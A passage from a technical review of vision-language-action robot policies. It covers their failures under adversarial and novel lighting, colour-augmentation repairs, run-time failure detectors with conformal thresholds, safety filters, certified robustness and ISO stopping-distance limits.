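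The main policy tested was SmolVLA, a small open-weight policy built on a vision-language model with 500 million parameters. On the Spatial suite, it completed 81.2% of rollouts under ordinary light, 15.4% under random spotlights and none under an optimised spotlight. Random spotlights were enough to cause most of the drop, so a tester could have found this weakness without optimising the lighting. OpenVLA's success rate on the same suite fell from 84.0% to 1.6% under an optimised spotlight.

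Watanabe and colleagues turned on the simulator's shadows and reflections for every test, including those under ordinary light. LIBERO leaves them off by default, and the policies had trained without them. Shadows and reflections alone can't explain the collapse, since SmolVLA still completed 81.2% of rollouts with them on under ordinary light. But a strong spotlight casts harder shadows than the ordinary lamps do, so the test combines a new light with effects that were missing from training. Running the same spotlights with shadows and reflections off would separate the two.

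### A repair that seems to work

The obvious remedy is data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images but keeps the demonstrated actions. Watanabe and colleagues trained a second SmolVLA on images with random changes in hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness. The augmentation could shift hue by any angle on the colour wheel, so a red bowl might appear in any colour.

| Success rate of SmolVLA, without → with augmentation | Spatial | Object | Long |
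|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary light | 81.2% → 79.4% | 89.4% → 89.8% | 58.4% → 50.2% |
| Random spotlights | 15.4% → 77.4% | 7.8% → 91.6% | 22.4% → 49.2% |
| Optimised spotlight | 0% → 78.8% | 0% → 93.2% | 0% → 47.2% |
| Gray images | 0% → 80.1% | 10.0% → 90.5% | 0% → 47.8% |

The augmented policy did almost as well under the optimised spotlight as under ordinary light, and on two suites it did slightly better under it than under random spotlights. A successful search against this policy should have found a light at least as harmful as a random one, so the spotlight was probably optimised against the undefended policy. Even so, the results under random spotlights are strong evidence that the augmented policy withstands most lights of this type.

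### The grayscale test

For the last row of the table, Watanabe and colleagues converted the camera images to grey during the test, without changing either policy. The undefended policy failed almost completely, while the augmented one did as well as it had in colour. They conclude that the augmented policy had learned to ignore colour and relied on shapes and positions instead.

The test takes little effort, but its result is easy to misread. The undefended policy failed because gray images were unfamiliar to it, not because the tasks require colour, since the augmented policy completed them without it. The augmented policy had trained on saturation levels from zero (gray) to four times normal. Its high score shows that it can manage without colour, but not that it ignores colour when colour is available. A policy that uses colour properly could pass the same test if its training had included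 some nearly gray images. To find out whether the policy still uses colour, a tester needs a task that requires it.

### Red and blue balls

Watanabe and colleagues built such a task with a small real arm and two cameras. A red ball and a blue ball of the same shape lie on the table, and the instruction names one of them. A comparison task has a single red ball that goes into a black bin, so colour doesn't matter. The policies trained on 240 demonstrations of the two-ball task and 50 of the single-ball task. The attack came from a programmable lamp, set to the most harmful of several settings that FLARE had found in simulation. The table of results includes ChromaGuard, the better repair. Each figure comes from 40 trials for the single-ball task and 80 for the two-ball task.

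| Success rate, normal → attacked light | One ball | Red or blue ball |
|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, no augmentation | 67.5% → 0% | 78.8% → 21.3% |
| SmolVLA, all properties varied | 77.5% → 67.5% | 48.8% → 37.5% |
| SmolVLA, ChromaGuard | 85.0% → 67.5% | 95.0% → 88.8% |
| π0.5, no augmentation | 77.5% → 25.0% | 47.5% → 18.8% |
| π0.5, all properties varied | 77.5% → 77.5% | 40.0% → 47.5% |
| π0.5, ChromaGuard | 80.0% → 77.5% | 51.3% → 55.0% |

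When there were two balls to choose between, training with every property varied reduced SmolVLA's success in normal light from 78.8% to 48.8%, although the same training looks like a clear success with one ball. The robot could still pick up and deliver a ball, but it often chose the wrong one. It grasped the wrong-coloured ball in 37 of its 41 failures, compared with 2 of 17 for the undefended policy. It delivered the right ball 39 times, so its choice between the two was about as accurate as chance.

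The hue augmentation explains this. Rotating the colour wheel by 120° makes the red ball look green and the blue ball look red. The instruction still refers to the red ball, but the demonstrated movement now goes to the one that looks green. Across all rotation angles, a ball's apparent colour doesn't indicate whether it is the target. The network could in principle compare the two balls' hues, since the difference between them stays the same, but it evidently didn't learn to from 240 demonstrations.

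### Leaving hue unchanged

ChromaGuard uses the same augmentation but leaves hue unchanged. It varies saturation from zero to four times normal and brightness from a fifth to three times normal, with smaller changes in contrast and sharpness. With ChromaGuard, SmolVLA succeeded in 95.0% of two-ball trials in normal light and 88.8% under attack. In normal light, it never took the wrong ball and succeeded more often than the undefended policy. Its success rate was higher because most of the undefended policy's failures were unrelated to colour, and the augmentation prevented many of them.

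In further tests of 40 trials each, keeping brightness fixed as well as hue reduced success under attack to 60.0%, and narrowing the ranges of brightness and saturation reduced it to 45.0%. Keeping saturation fixed made almost no difference (87.5%). None of these versions took the wrong ball in normal light, so fixing hue seems to be enough to preserve the distinction between red and blue.

Red and pink are a harder pair because they differ mainly in saturation and brightness, which ChromaGuard does vary. SmolVLA with ChromaGuard chose correctly and completed the task in 82.5% of trials in normal light and 72.5% under attack, better than either alternative. But all 11 failures under attack were wrong choices of colour. If a robot has to distinguish such colours at a site, it may be better not to vary saturation either, since varying it added so little.

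The results for π0.5 are much weaker. With ChromaGuard it succeeded in 51.3% of the two-ball trials in normal light, and all 39 of its failures were wrong choices, so it was guessing. It was also guessing without any augmentation, with 38 successes and 35 wrong choices. Because π0.5 couldn't tell the balls apart to begin with, this experiment doesn't show whether ChromaGuard would have preserved that ability. Watanabe and colleagues suspect the model's pre-training is the cause. Fine-tuning could also be responsible, and so could image size, since π0.5 received images less than half as wide as SmolVLA's.

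In practice, ChromaGuard is domain randomisation. Watanabe and colleagues write its objective as adversarial training against the most harmful alteration of each image, but finding that alteration every time would take too much computing, so they draw alterations uniformly at random. The method may still work well, because they draw from wide ranges. But the 88.8% success rate was measured under one strong attack, and a new search against the repaired policy might find lighting under which it fails more often.

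### Two worst lights for the same model

The real spotlight cut π0.5's success with one ball from 77.5% to 25.0%. π0.5 still completed 88% of its rollouts under the worst light that Liu and colleagues found with Eva-VLA. Depending on which study they read, someone could conclude that a single lamp can disable π0.5 or that it hardly needs protection from bad light.

The lights were very different. Eva-VLA's light is a soft, colourless patch, and Liu and colleagues limited its strength to avoid completely over- or underexposed images. The real lamp shone red, green or blue and cast real shadows. The cameras also adjusted their exposure and white balance automatically, so a lamp aimed at one part of the table could change the whole image. The policies differed too, since one had learned 40 simulated tasks and the other a single task from 50 demonstrations on a real arm. Nobody has tested these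 differences one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributes to the 63-point gap.

OpenVLA allows a closer comparison, since both groups tested it in simulation on the Spatial suite. Its success rate in ordinary light was about 84% in both studies. The worst light reduced this to 45% in Eva-VLA and 1.6% with FLARE. The tasks and the simulated robot were the same here, so most of the gap probably comes from the light, how the simulator rendered it, and the search for the worst case. Colour is a likely cause, because OpenVLA also did very badly on the light variants of LIBERO-Plus, which include coloured light.

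Both results can be correct for their own uncertainty sets. The packing table has white lamps and a window, so a saturated green spotlight is outside the measured range. But low sun casts hard shadows, which Eva-VLA's light model leaves out, and makes cameras change their exposure. The most useful test would be to shine a bright white lamp from the angle of the low sun, with the robot's own cameras on their usual settings.

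### A task for every property that training varies

The red and blue balls suggest a general check. For each property that training varies, the tester should include a task in which that property determines the right action. For a robot that packs bottles, the list might look like this:

| Training varies | Task that depends on it |
|---|---|
| Hue | Take the bottle with the red cap, not the blue one |
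| Saturation | Take the red cap, not the pink one |
| Brightness | Use the dark gray tray, not the light gray one |
| Sharpness | Choose between two bottles by the small print on their labels |
| Surface texture | Put the bottle on the ribbed mat, not the smooth one |
| Background and clutter | Go around a box that stands in the way |
| Commands | Put a bottle into a tight slot |

The tester should run the original and hardened policies from the same starting states, in both ordinary and changed conditions. When there are two options, a policy that ignores the property still picks correctly half the time, so a success rate near 50% means it can no longer tell the options apart. Counting wrong choices separately from dropped bottles makes this easier to detect. If the original policy was already guessing, as π0.5 was, the task can't reveal a loss, and the owner needs to fix the guessing first.

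The relevant property may belong to something the robot never touches. In *RoboMP-DINOv2*, Qi and Yang (2026) simulated a kitchen where a green stove light means the robot should take the pot off the stove and a red one means it should put butter in the pot. A policy trained on images with randomised colours throughout succeeded 25% of the time under the green light and 19% under the red. Their own method, which randomises only the colours of the objects to be handled, succeeded 88% of the time under green and 71% under red. It uses a different vision encoder, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of randomising fewer colours. Because it recolours the objects to be handled, it would probably do badly with the red and blue balls. ChromaGuard keeps hue everywhere, but it doesn't prepare the policy for objects in new colours.

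Keeping hue completely fixed may go too far, because cameras differ in how they record colour. *SimWeaver* (2026) describes policies trained in simulation to handle soft objects, with hue shifted by up to 54° either way (0.15 of a full turn), a range based on measurements of three real cameras. Policies trained without any colour or brightness augmentation failed every real trial, though that doesn't show how much the hue changes contributed. Red and blue are 120° apart, so their shifted ranges don't overlap, but red and orange are only about 30° apart and theirs would. A reasonable rule is to keep the maximum shift below half the distance between the closest hues that any task has to distinguish.

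Recolouring demonstrations can even teach a policy to use colour, if the instruction names the object's new colour. *ReShoot* (2026) reports a test in which a real robot had to pick the named cube when another cube was present. Adding recoloured demonstrations raised its successes from 0 to 9 in 21 trials. This is modest evidence, since a robot that chose at random and made no other mistakes would do about as well.

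The same problem appeared earlier in image recognition. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed that networks can be too insensitive to changes that matter as well as too sensitive to those that don't. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, then showed that some defences make the insensitivity worse. They tested a handwritten-digit classifier that was mathematically guaranteed, for 87% of the test images, to keep its correct answer under any change below a certain size. They redrew digits by hand within that limit so that people usually read them as a different digit, and the classifier agreed with people on only 12% of the redrawn images. The guarantee was valid, but it included changes that should have altered the answer.

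### Does robustness cost ordinary performance?

Many researchers expect robust training to lower success under ordinary conditions. The best evidence comes from smaller networks trained against worst-case pixel noise. Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, tested 456 models on three robot-learning tasks, including driving, and found that the loss of ordinary accuracy outweighed the gain in robustness by about ten to one. The training didn't help with real changes in light either. None of the driving models trained this way on summer and winter scenes could cope with autumn or night scenes.

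Tai (2026), in *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free*, puts the usual cost of adversarial fine-tuning for VLA policies at 5% to 15% of clean accuracy and argues that some trade-off is unavoidable. The argument uses mutual information $I$, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let $A^*$ be the demonstrator's action, $A$ the policy's action for image $X$, and $\tilde{A}$ its action for the image $\tilde{X}$ after an attack $\delta$. Then

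$$\underbrace{I(A^*; A)}_{\text{capability}} + \underbrace{I(A; \tilde{A}) - I(A; \delta)}_{\text{robustness}} \;\le\; H(A^*) + I(X; \tilde{X}),$$

where $H(A^*)$ is the amount of information in the demonstrator's actions.

The inequality is correct, but it doesn't establish a trade-off. The proof shows that capability is at most $H(A^*)$ and robustness is at most $I(X;\tilde{X})$, then adds the two limits. Raising capability to its limit leaves the limit on robustness unchanged. A policy that outputs the right action with or without an attack does well on both, and the inequality doesn't rule it out. The combined limit is also far away in practice. For OpenVLA, Tai estimates it at about 5,000 units and capability at about 7.5. A tighter version of the bound gives 86 to 142 units, still more than ten times the capability.

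The measured loss in clean success is often small for VLA policies. Guo et al.'s RobustVLA lowered π0's clean success by half a point, and retraining on harmful lights and poses from Eva-VLA lowered π0.5's by one point. The patch defence by Xu, Koh and colleagues raised OpenVLA's clean failure rate by 1.6 points, but it reduced failures under two types of patch from other researchers by 19 and 36 points. ChromaGuard improved SmolVLA's success in normal light, but the broad colour augmentation lowered SmolVLA's success on the Long suite from 58.4% to 50.2%. That drop is larger than chance in the rollouts would explain, though each figure comes from a single training run.

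One reason for the smaller losses may be model size. Lechner and colleagues cite a theoretical result that a network needs many more parameters to fit its data smoothly than just to fit them. Their driving networks had at most 7.7 million parameters, while OpenVLA has 7 billion. Another possible reason is that most of these methods use random or mild changes that leave the right action the same, so the policy need not lose accuracy. Robustness and accuracy necessarily conflict only when the training covers changes that should alter the action, as with the turned colour wheel.

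But a policy with a good clean score may still have lost something. In *VLA-Retain*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) retrained the vision modules of five policies on images with either changed camera views or sensor noise. They ran each policy on the same 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants before and after retraining. The table shows the results for camera views, in percentage points.

| Change in success | Camera views | Average of the other six factors | Worst other factor |
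|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | +69.4 | −4.6 | −10.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | +39.3 | +1.4 | −2.8 |
| NORA-1.5 | +28.7 | −10.1 | −17.8 |
| π0.5 | +22.0 | −0.3 | −3.9 |
| InternVLA-A1.5 | +2.6 | −5.2 | −12.4 |

Across both kinds of retraining, average success under the other factors fell in eight of ten cases. Success with reworded instructions fell in nine of ten, although the retraining had changed only the part of the network that processes images. Success on the unchanged tasks fell by at most 3.8 points in all but one case, so a tester who checked only those tasks would have missed most of the losses. The size of the intended gain did not predict the losses either.

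Xu, Chen and colleagues found no remedy that worked for every policy. Training on a broader mix of changes gave better overall scores, but each of the five policies still got worse on at least one factor. A penalty that keeps the vision module's output close to the original turned X-VLA's average loss of 4.6 points on the other factors into a gain of 1.2, but it turned OpenVLA-OFT's gain of 1.4 points into a loss of 23.1. Anyone who retrains a policy to fix one weakness should therefore retest the new weights on the full list of perturbations and on the tasks that depend on the properties varied in training.

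## Monitoring and restraining the policy at run time

No matter how many conditions are tested, a working robot will eventually encounter one that wasn't. Somebody may hang a mirror on the wall by the packing table, or a supplier may switch to transparent bottles. The system around the policy then has to detect trouble and limit the harm. It can repair the image before the policy receives it, raise an alarm when a rollout seems to be failing, or override a command before it reaches the motors.

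### Repairing the image

Hancock, Ren and Majumdar (2024), in *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust*, explain how BYOVLA chooses what to edit in the camera image:

1. A vision-language model lists the objects and background areas that don't matter for the task, and a segmentation program finds their pixels.
2. The program blurs each of those objects, or adds noise to each background area, and runs the policy on the altered image.
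3. If the planned movement changes by more than a threshold (2 millimetres for an object, 1 for a background area), an image editor paints out the object or recolours the area.

In a toy kitchen, OpenVLA put an eggplant in a pot in every trial, but clutter or a new background cut its success by 40 points. BYOVLA recovered 20 to 25 of those points, though with 15 trials per condition, chance could explain a gain of that size. The evidence is better for Octo, an older and much smaller policy, which was tested in 30 trials with clutter. BYOVLA restored Octo's success to its usual 67%, but painting out every irrelevant object did not. Hancock and colleagues think this is because Octo had trained on cluttered scenes, so an emptied one was unfamiliar.

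Each repair takes about two seconds, while Octo on its own outputs 13 actions a second. Because nothing else in the kitchen moved, Hancock and colleagues needed to choose what to edit only at the start of each trial. Where people move around, the program would have to check every image, and a person can walk three metres during a two-second repair.

The experiments changed objects and backgrounds but not the lighting. The effects of low sun would be harder to remove because the light also falls on the bottle and the gripper, which the editor can't paint out. The editor can also remove something important. If the vision-language model lists a person's hand as irrelevant to packing bottles, the policy receives an image without the hand. Any check for people should therefore use the original image.

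*ActFovea* (2026), a newer method, can also stop the robot. It compares the motion in the camera images with the motion of the arm. If the arm moves and the image stays the same, for instance, the camera has probably frozen. For faults that it can repair, it builds a corrected image and checks the resulting actions before using them. With π0 in LIBERO, this raised success from 49.3% to 90.3% when something covered part of the image. Gains were smaller when the images arrived late (9.8 points) or the actions drifted (7.0 points). When old images replaced the live ones, ActFovea stopped the robot safely in every trial.

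### Signs that a rollout is failing

A policy's internal computations can indicate that it is likely to fail. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network to compute a failure score from the vectors in the policy's last layer, using rollouts labelled only as successes or failures. The network adds less than a millisecond to each decision.

On simulated tasks it had not been trained on, the detector gave a failed rollout a higher score than a successful one about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On a real arm with more varied tasks, the figure was at most 64%. Some alarms on the real arm came only after the object had slipped or the arm had frozen, which was too late to prevent the failure but still early enough to call an operator.

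Failure detectors are easy to overrate on LIBERO because failed rollouts run until the time limit, while successful ones end early. A detector that only measured elapsed time would seem perfect. *SAFE* corrects for this by cutting all rollouts of a task to the same length. A buyer needs to know whether a quoted detection rate includes this correction and how early the alarms came.

Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, use disagreement between copies of a policy instead. They fine-tune the same base policy twice on the same data in different random orders. Where the data determine the action clearly, the two copies should output similar velocities. In an unfamiliar scene they are more likely to differ. Starting both from the same noise, the program follows the flow of one copy and adds up the differences:

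$$u = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\tau} \frac{\tau}{1-\tau}\,\big\|v_1(A^\tau, o) - v_2(A^\tau, o)\big\|^2.$$

Here $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two velocities and $N$ is the number of steps. The program then repeats this along the other copy's flow and averages the results. Late differences count more because little noise is left to obscure them. A velocity difference of 0.4 adds 0.16 to the sum halfway through the flow, at $\tau = 0.5$, and 1.44 at $\tau = 0.9$. For exact flows, the score approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two copies' action distributions.

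Römer and colleagues measure balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone. Guessing gives 50%. Their method reached 79% on LIBERO-Plus and 72% over all tests, 8 points more than the best alternative. It left 81% of successful rollouts alone, so if both averages cover the same tests, it caught about 63% of the failures. On a real arm with unfamiliar objects in the background, cheaper versions were only a little less accurate:

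| Copies compared | Balanced accuracy | Added time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 78% | 251 ms |
| Two | 73% | 89 ms |
| Two, at a single point of a single flow | 70% | 32 ms |
| One policy and a version with randomly altered weights | 68% | 29 ms |

Copies of one policy share its blind spots. If someone moves a bottle, two copies may both reach with high confidence for the position they memorised. If the bottle is heavier than it looks, they will both lift it in the same way.

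### Setting the alarm threshold

A failure score is useful only with a threshold above which the robot stops. Conformal calibration sets this threshold so that the false alarm rate has a known limit. Suppose the owner of the packing table records 99 successful rollouts and sorts the highest failure score from each, from lowest to highest. The threshold is the 95th score.

Now take one more successful rollout under the same conditions. Its highest score is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks among all 100 scores. It exceeds the threshold only if its rank is 96 or higher, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5 in 100. In general, for $n$ successful rollouts and a false-alarm limit $\alpha$, the threshold is the score with rank

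$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

The calculation works for any score, good or bad, but needs enough rollouts. With only ten, as Römer and colleagues had for each real task, the lowest false-alarm limit it can guarantee is 1 in 11, or about 9%. The 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 rollouts the owner might have recorded, and about one set in 20 gives a threshold with a true false-alarm rate above 9%.

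The scores must also be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the order of the 100 rollouts would not change their joint probability. That fails if the owner recorded the first 99 in June and the last one happens in December. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) limits its guarantee to successful rollouts under the calibration conditions and tests performance under other conditions experimentally. It also uses a constant threshold, whereas the threshold in *SAFE* varies over the rollout. A changed scene can slow the robot down, so that a threshold set for step 100 is applied at a different stage of the task.

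### How far the limit can slip

If the conditions change by a known amount, the guarantee weakens by a known amount. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event. A false alarm is such an event. If the scores of successful rollouts under the new light are at a distance of 0.3 from the old ones, then

$$P_{\text{new}}(\text{false alarm}) \le 0.05 + 0.30 = 35\%.$$

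A distance of 0.3 could arise if 70% of successful rollouts took place under the old conditions and the other 30% in a new kind of glare. If every rollout in the glare set off the alarm, the false-alarm rate would be $0.70 \times 5\% + 30\% = 33.5\%$, nearly as high as the bound. If the new scores didn't overlap with the old ones at all, the distance would be 1 and the bound would be useless.

The owner can rarely measure this distance. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls estimating it impractical without the probability densities of both distributions, and develops other ways to estimate the loss. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) proves a similar bound for a version of the method that weights the calibration examples. An owner who expects low sun could give more weight to rollouts recorded on winter afternoons, which tightens the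 bound if those rollouts are more like the new ones.

Measured false-alarm rates rise under distribution shift. On unfamiliar tasks, the SAFE detector exceeded its set false-alarm rate on three of five benchmarks. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) calibrated SAFE on ordinary LIBERO rollouts, then ran it with π0 on LIBERO-Plus. Judging from their scores, a 5% limit led to false alarms in about 20% of successful rollouts. Adding rollouts with extra objects and reworded instructions to the detector's training and calibration data roughly halved that rate. Rajaprakash and colleagues note that this does not restore the formal guarantee.

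They also trained detectors on added rollouts with three kinds of light and three table surfaces. These mostly did worse than detectors trained on rollouts with extra objects and reworded instructions. But the tests covered LIBERO-Plus rollouts in general, so they don't show whether varied light in training helps a detector under new light.

### Missed failures

Conformal calibration limits false alarms but not missed failures. After calibration, even a detector that output random numbers would raise false alarms in at most 5% of successful rollouts, but it would catch only about 5% of failures. The owner could calibrate a second threshold on failed rollouts, but a policy that fails 2% of the time needs about 5,000 rollouts to produce 99 failures. Failures under a new condition may also look different from the recorded ones.

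The usefulness of an alarm depends on how often the policy fails. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rollouts fail, and the detector catches 60% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It gives 30 correct alarms and about 48 false ones, and misses 20 failures. At a false-alarm rate of 35%, it would give over 330 false alarms, and the operator would probably start to ignore the alarms.

On a real arm running π0, the failure detectors in *SAFECAST* did worse than a rule that raises the alarm in every rollout. The measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Averaged over nine threshold settings, it was 0.41 for SAFE and 0.54 for SAFECAST, while the always-alarm rule would score 0.73. That rule scores well partly because more than half of the rollouts failed, but the result is still a reason to test such a detector at the site before relying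 on it.

### Overriding unsafe actions

A safety filter checks each command before the robot carries it out, and replaces it if it would lead to danger. It must check whether the robot would still have a safe way to continue after the command, not just whether the robot is safe now. If the hand is 10 centimetres from an obstacle and needs 15 centimetres to stop, it has not hit anything yet, but a collision is already certain.

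Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, train a network to estimate this. Let $\ell(s)$ be a safety margin that is positive when state $s$ is safe and negative when it is not. The network learns a value $Q(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting as safely as possible:

$$Q(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s) + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(s),\; \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big]\Big\}.$$

This equation takes a minimum where the ordinary Bellman equation adds up rewards, so one dangerous moment ahead is enough to lower the value, and good moments cannot make up for it. With $\gamma$ close to 1, a positive value means roughly that the robot can still stay safe.

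To compute the margin, a vision-language model scores each camera image on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is. A simple statistical model then converts these scores into the margin. It is fitted using one label per rollout, which records whether anything unsafe happened.

ShieldVLA uses the safety value only during training. If the value of the policy's intended action is above a threshold, the policy trains on the task reward alone. Otherwise, it trains only to choose actions with a higher safety value, which teaches it to recover. The finished robot runs the policy with no filter, although the same estimate could be used to override the policy at run time.

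All the tests were in simulation, and a rollout counted as a success only if it reached the goal without breaking the safety rule. When an arm running OpenVLA-OFT had to reach past a cylinder, it succeeded in 10% of rollouts with ordinary training, 34% with SafeVLA (an earlier method that penalises unsafe behaviour everywhere) and 45% with ShieldVLA.

The comparison also included a filter that overrides a fixed policy at run time. With the filter, the policy succeeded in 29% of the arm rollouts. In home-robot navigation, the filter led to slightly fewer violations than ShieldVLA, but the success rate was 24%, compared with 45% for a policy without any safety method. The filter evidently made the robot safer partly by preventing it from finishing its tasks.

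### A safety estimate under new colours and light

Tayal and Nambi then tested the wheeled robots, but not the arm, under changed colours and lighting, without further training. The table gives the average safety cost per rollout for SafeVLA and ShieldVLA. For the small robot, the cost is the number of steps it spends within 60 centimetres of an obstacle.

| Safety cost, SafeVLA → ShieldVLA | Small robot, navigation | Home robot, navigation | Home robot, fetching |
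|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 14.6 → 6.9 | 1.8 → 1.4 | 9.0 → 5.5 |
| New colours | 22.6 → 7.8 | 3.4 → 1.2 | 15.1 → 6.2 |
| New light | 22.7 → 5.7 | 2.3 → 0.9 | 8.3 → 6.3 |
| Both | 22.7 → 10.7 | 3.3 → 0.8 | 12.7 → 7.2 |

ShieldVLA had the lower cost in every case, and its success rates changed by at most 5 points. Tayal and Nambi say this is because the safety estimate becomes more cautious when the images are unfamiliar, so the gate switches to recovery earlier. That can't be the direct cause if, as they describe, the robot runs without the gate. Another possible explanation is that the policy learned cautious habits that carry over to new colours.

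The caution also varied by robot and task. Only the home robot's navigation had a lower cost in all three changed conditions. When colours and light changed together, the cost rose by about half for the small robot and by almost a third for fetching.

There is no general reason to expect a network to err on the side of caution. The safety estimate uses the same kind of camera image as the policy, and in the arm test its image encoder started from the policy's own weights. If glare hides the edge of an obstacle, the policy may steer towards the obstacle while the safety estimate stays high. The labels behind the estimate are also unreliable for images taken just before contact, where they matter most. On those images, the best version of the scoring ranked a dangerous image above a safe one only 61% of the time.

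An override should therefore use at least one sensor that doesn't share the policy's weaknesses. For example, a new tablecloth doesn't affect a laser scanner that detects people near the table.

### What a certificate proves

Certified methods replace measured robustness with a proof. In randomised smoothing, the robot runs the network many times on the same image, adds fresh random noise each time, and uses the most common output. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that if this output has a probability of at least $p$ (above one half), no change to the image smaller than

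$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter it. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares over all pixel values. The proof holds for any network, so it could apply to OpenVLA's action tokens.

The certificate covers faint noise but hardly any change of lighting. With pixel values from 0 to 1, noise of 0.1 and $p = 99\%$, the radius is 0.23. OpenVLA's image has about 150,000 values, so brightening all of them equally reaches the radius at 0.15 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. A shadow that lowers one colour value of one pixel from 200 to 90 changes it by 0.43 on the 0-to-1 scale, which exceeds the radius.

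A variant randomises one brightness setting for the whole image instead of randomising each pixel separately. With the same numbers, it covers a uniform brightness change of up to 59 on the usual scale, except at pixels that reach pure black or white. It doesn't cover a shadow, a coloured lamp or a new texture, because each certificate applies only to the kind of change that the noise imitates.

Certificates are also slow to compute. It takes 688 runs, all giving the same action, to establish with 99.9% confidence that $p$ is at least 99%. OpenVLA produces six actions a second, so certifying one action would take almost two minutes unless several processors shared the work. The policy also has to work well on noisy images.

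A certificate for one action doesn't cover the whole task. It proves only that the action stays the same, even if that action is wrong. It covers only the image the robot tested, and if the policy has continuous outputs, the robot can still move slightly differently within the certified bounds. The next image then shows a slightly different state, which needs its own certificate. The small chance of a sampling error also adds up, from 0.1% for one action to as much as 22% over 220 actions. The certificate also assumes that the physics has not changed.

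Aounon Kumar and colleagues extended the method to whole rollouts in 2021, by limiting the total change over all images. If a policy succeeds 95% of the time with noise of 0.1 in every image, and the total change is at most 0.1, its success rate is at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(0.95) - 0.1/0.1\big) = 74\%.$$

Spread evenly over 220 images, that change is less than 0.005 per pixel value on the scale of 0 to 255. The guarantee therefore holds only for changes far smaller than those a new lamp would cause.

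### Limits outside the network

A separate safety controller can limit the robot's speed, force and workspace whatever the policy outputs. It reads the joint sensors, and sometimes a scanner that detects people, and slows the robot or stops its motors when it reaches a limit. The speed limit still applies if new lighting causes the policy to output a wild movement.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) issued the current edition of its industrial robot safety standard, ISO 10218, in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete installation, including the gripper and the objects it handles. The new edition includes ISO's earlier guidance on robots that share a space with people. Two of its methods suit the packing table.

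One safeguard is to keep the robot far enough from people that it can always stop in time. Suppose the hand moves at 0.5 metres per second, the system takes 0.1 seconds to react and the arm takes 0.3 seconds to brake. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second, the usual design value, covers 0.64 metres in those 0.4 seconds. The hand covers 0.05 metres before braking and about 0.08 while braking. The robot must therefore start to stop when the person is about 0.77 metres away, plus an allowance for sensor errors. If the hand moves at half the speed and the arm brakes in half the time, the distance before that allowance is 0.44 metres.

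The other method allows contact but limits its force. Under the guidance, a robot may press on a person's hand with at most 140 newtons, or twice that in a brief impact. Such a limit also guards against the danger noted for RoboAda, which might send larger commands when the arm is blocked. But a force that is acceptable for a hand can crush a bottle or an egg, so protecting the goods requires a separate, lower limit.

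External limits do not make the policy better at its task, so a robot that stays within them can still drop a bottle or pack the wrong one. It can also injure someone with a light touch if it is holding something sharp. Stopping can also cause harm, for example when the gripper has trapped someone's finger. The owner has to define a safe stop for each stage of the task and test it.

### Mathematical, statistical and measured guarantees

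A mathematical guarantee is certain if its assumptions hold, while a statistical guarantee holds with a stated probability. A measured result describes what happened in a test, and applying it elsewhere takes judgement.

| Claim | Kind | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The return of Zhang et al.'s RobustVLA has a lower bound | Mathematical | The constants in the bound exist and someone knows them |
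| No small image change alters the smoothed action | Mathematical, with a statistical estimate of $p$ | The change is within the radius and of the certified kind |
| At most 5% of successful rollouts cause an alarm | Statistical | New rollouts are exchangeable with the calibration rollouts |
| At most 35% do so after a shift | Statistical | The total variation distance is at most 0.3 |
| The robot stops before it reaches a person | Mathematical, with measured inputs | The speeds and stopping times are right, and the sensor and brakes work |
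| The detector catches 63% of failures | Measured | Failures at the site resemble those in the test |
| ShieldVLA reduces violations under new light | Measured | The site resembles the simulator |
| BYOVLA recovers success lost to clutter | Measured | The scene is static and the list of irrelevant objects is right |

The stopping distance is a more useful basis for a safety claim than the mathematical bound for RobustVLA, which is far too loose to support one. Calculating the distance takes simple arithmetic on quantities that a technician can measure and recheck every year. Engineers commonly build such stopping functions to a rating that allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, and no test of a VLA policy comes near demonstrating that level of reliability.

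The owner can therefore defend a claim that, in low sun, the arm will stop before it hits someone, even if nobody has tested the policy in that light. The owner still needs rollouts in low sun to support a claim that the robot will pack the bottles correctly.
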